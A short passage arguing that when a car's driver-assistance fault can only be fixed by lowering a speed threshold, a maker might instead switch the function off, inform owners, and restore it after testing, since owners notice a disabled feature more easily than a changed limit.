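The hardest case is a dangerous fault that the maker can fix only by leaving more to the driver, for example by lowering the speed above which a car no longer responds to stationary vehicles. The maker could switch the whole function off, tell owners why, and restore it after testing the new limit. Owners would lose a convenience for a few months, but they would learn that the function is off much more easily than they would learn a new speed threshold.
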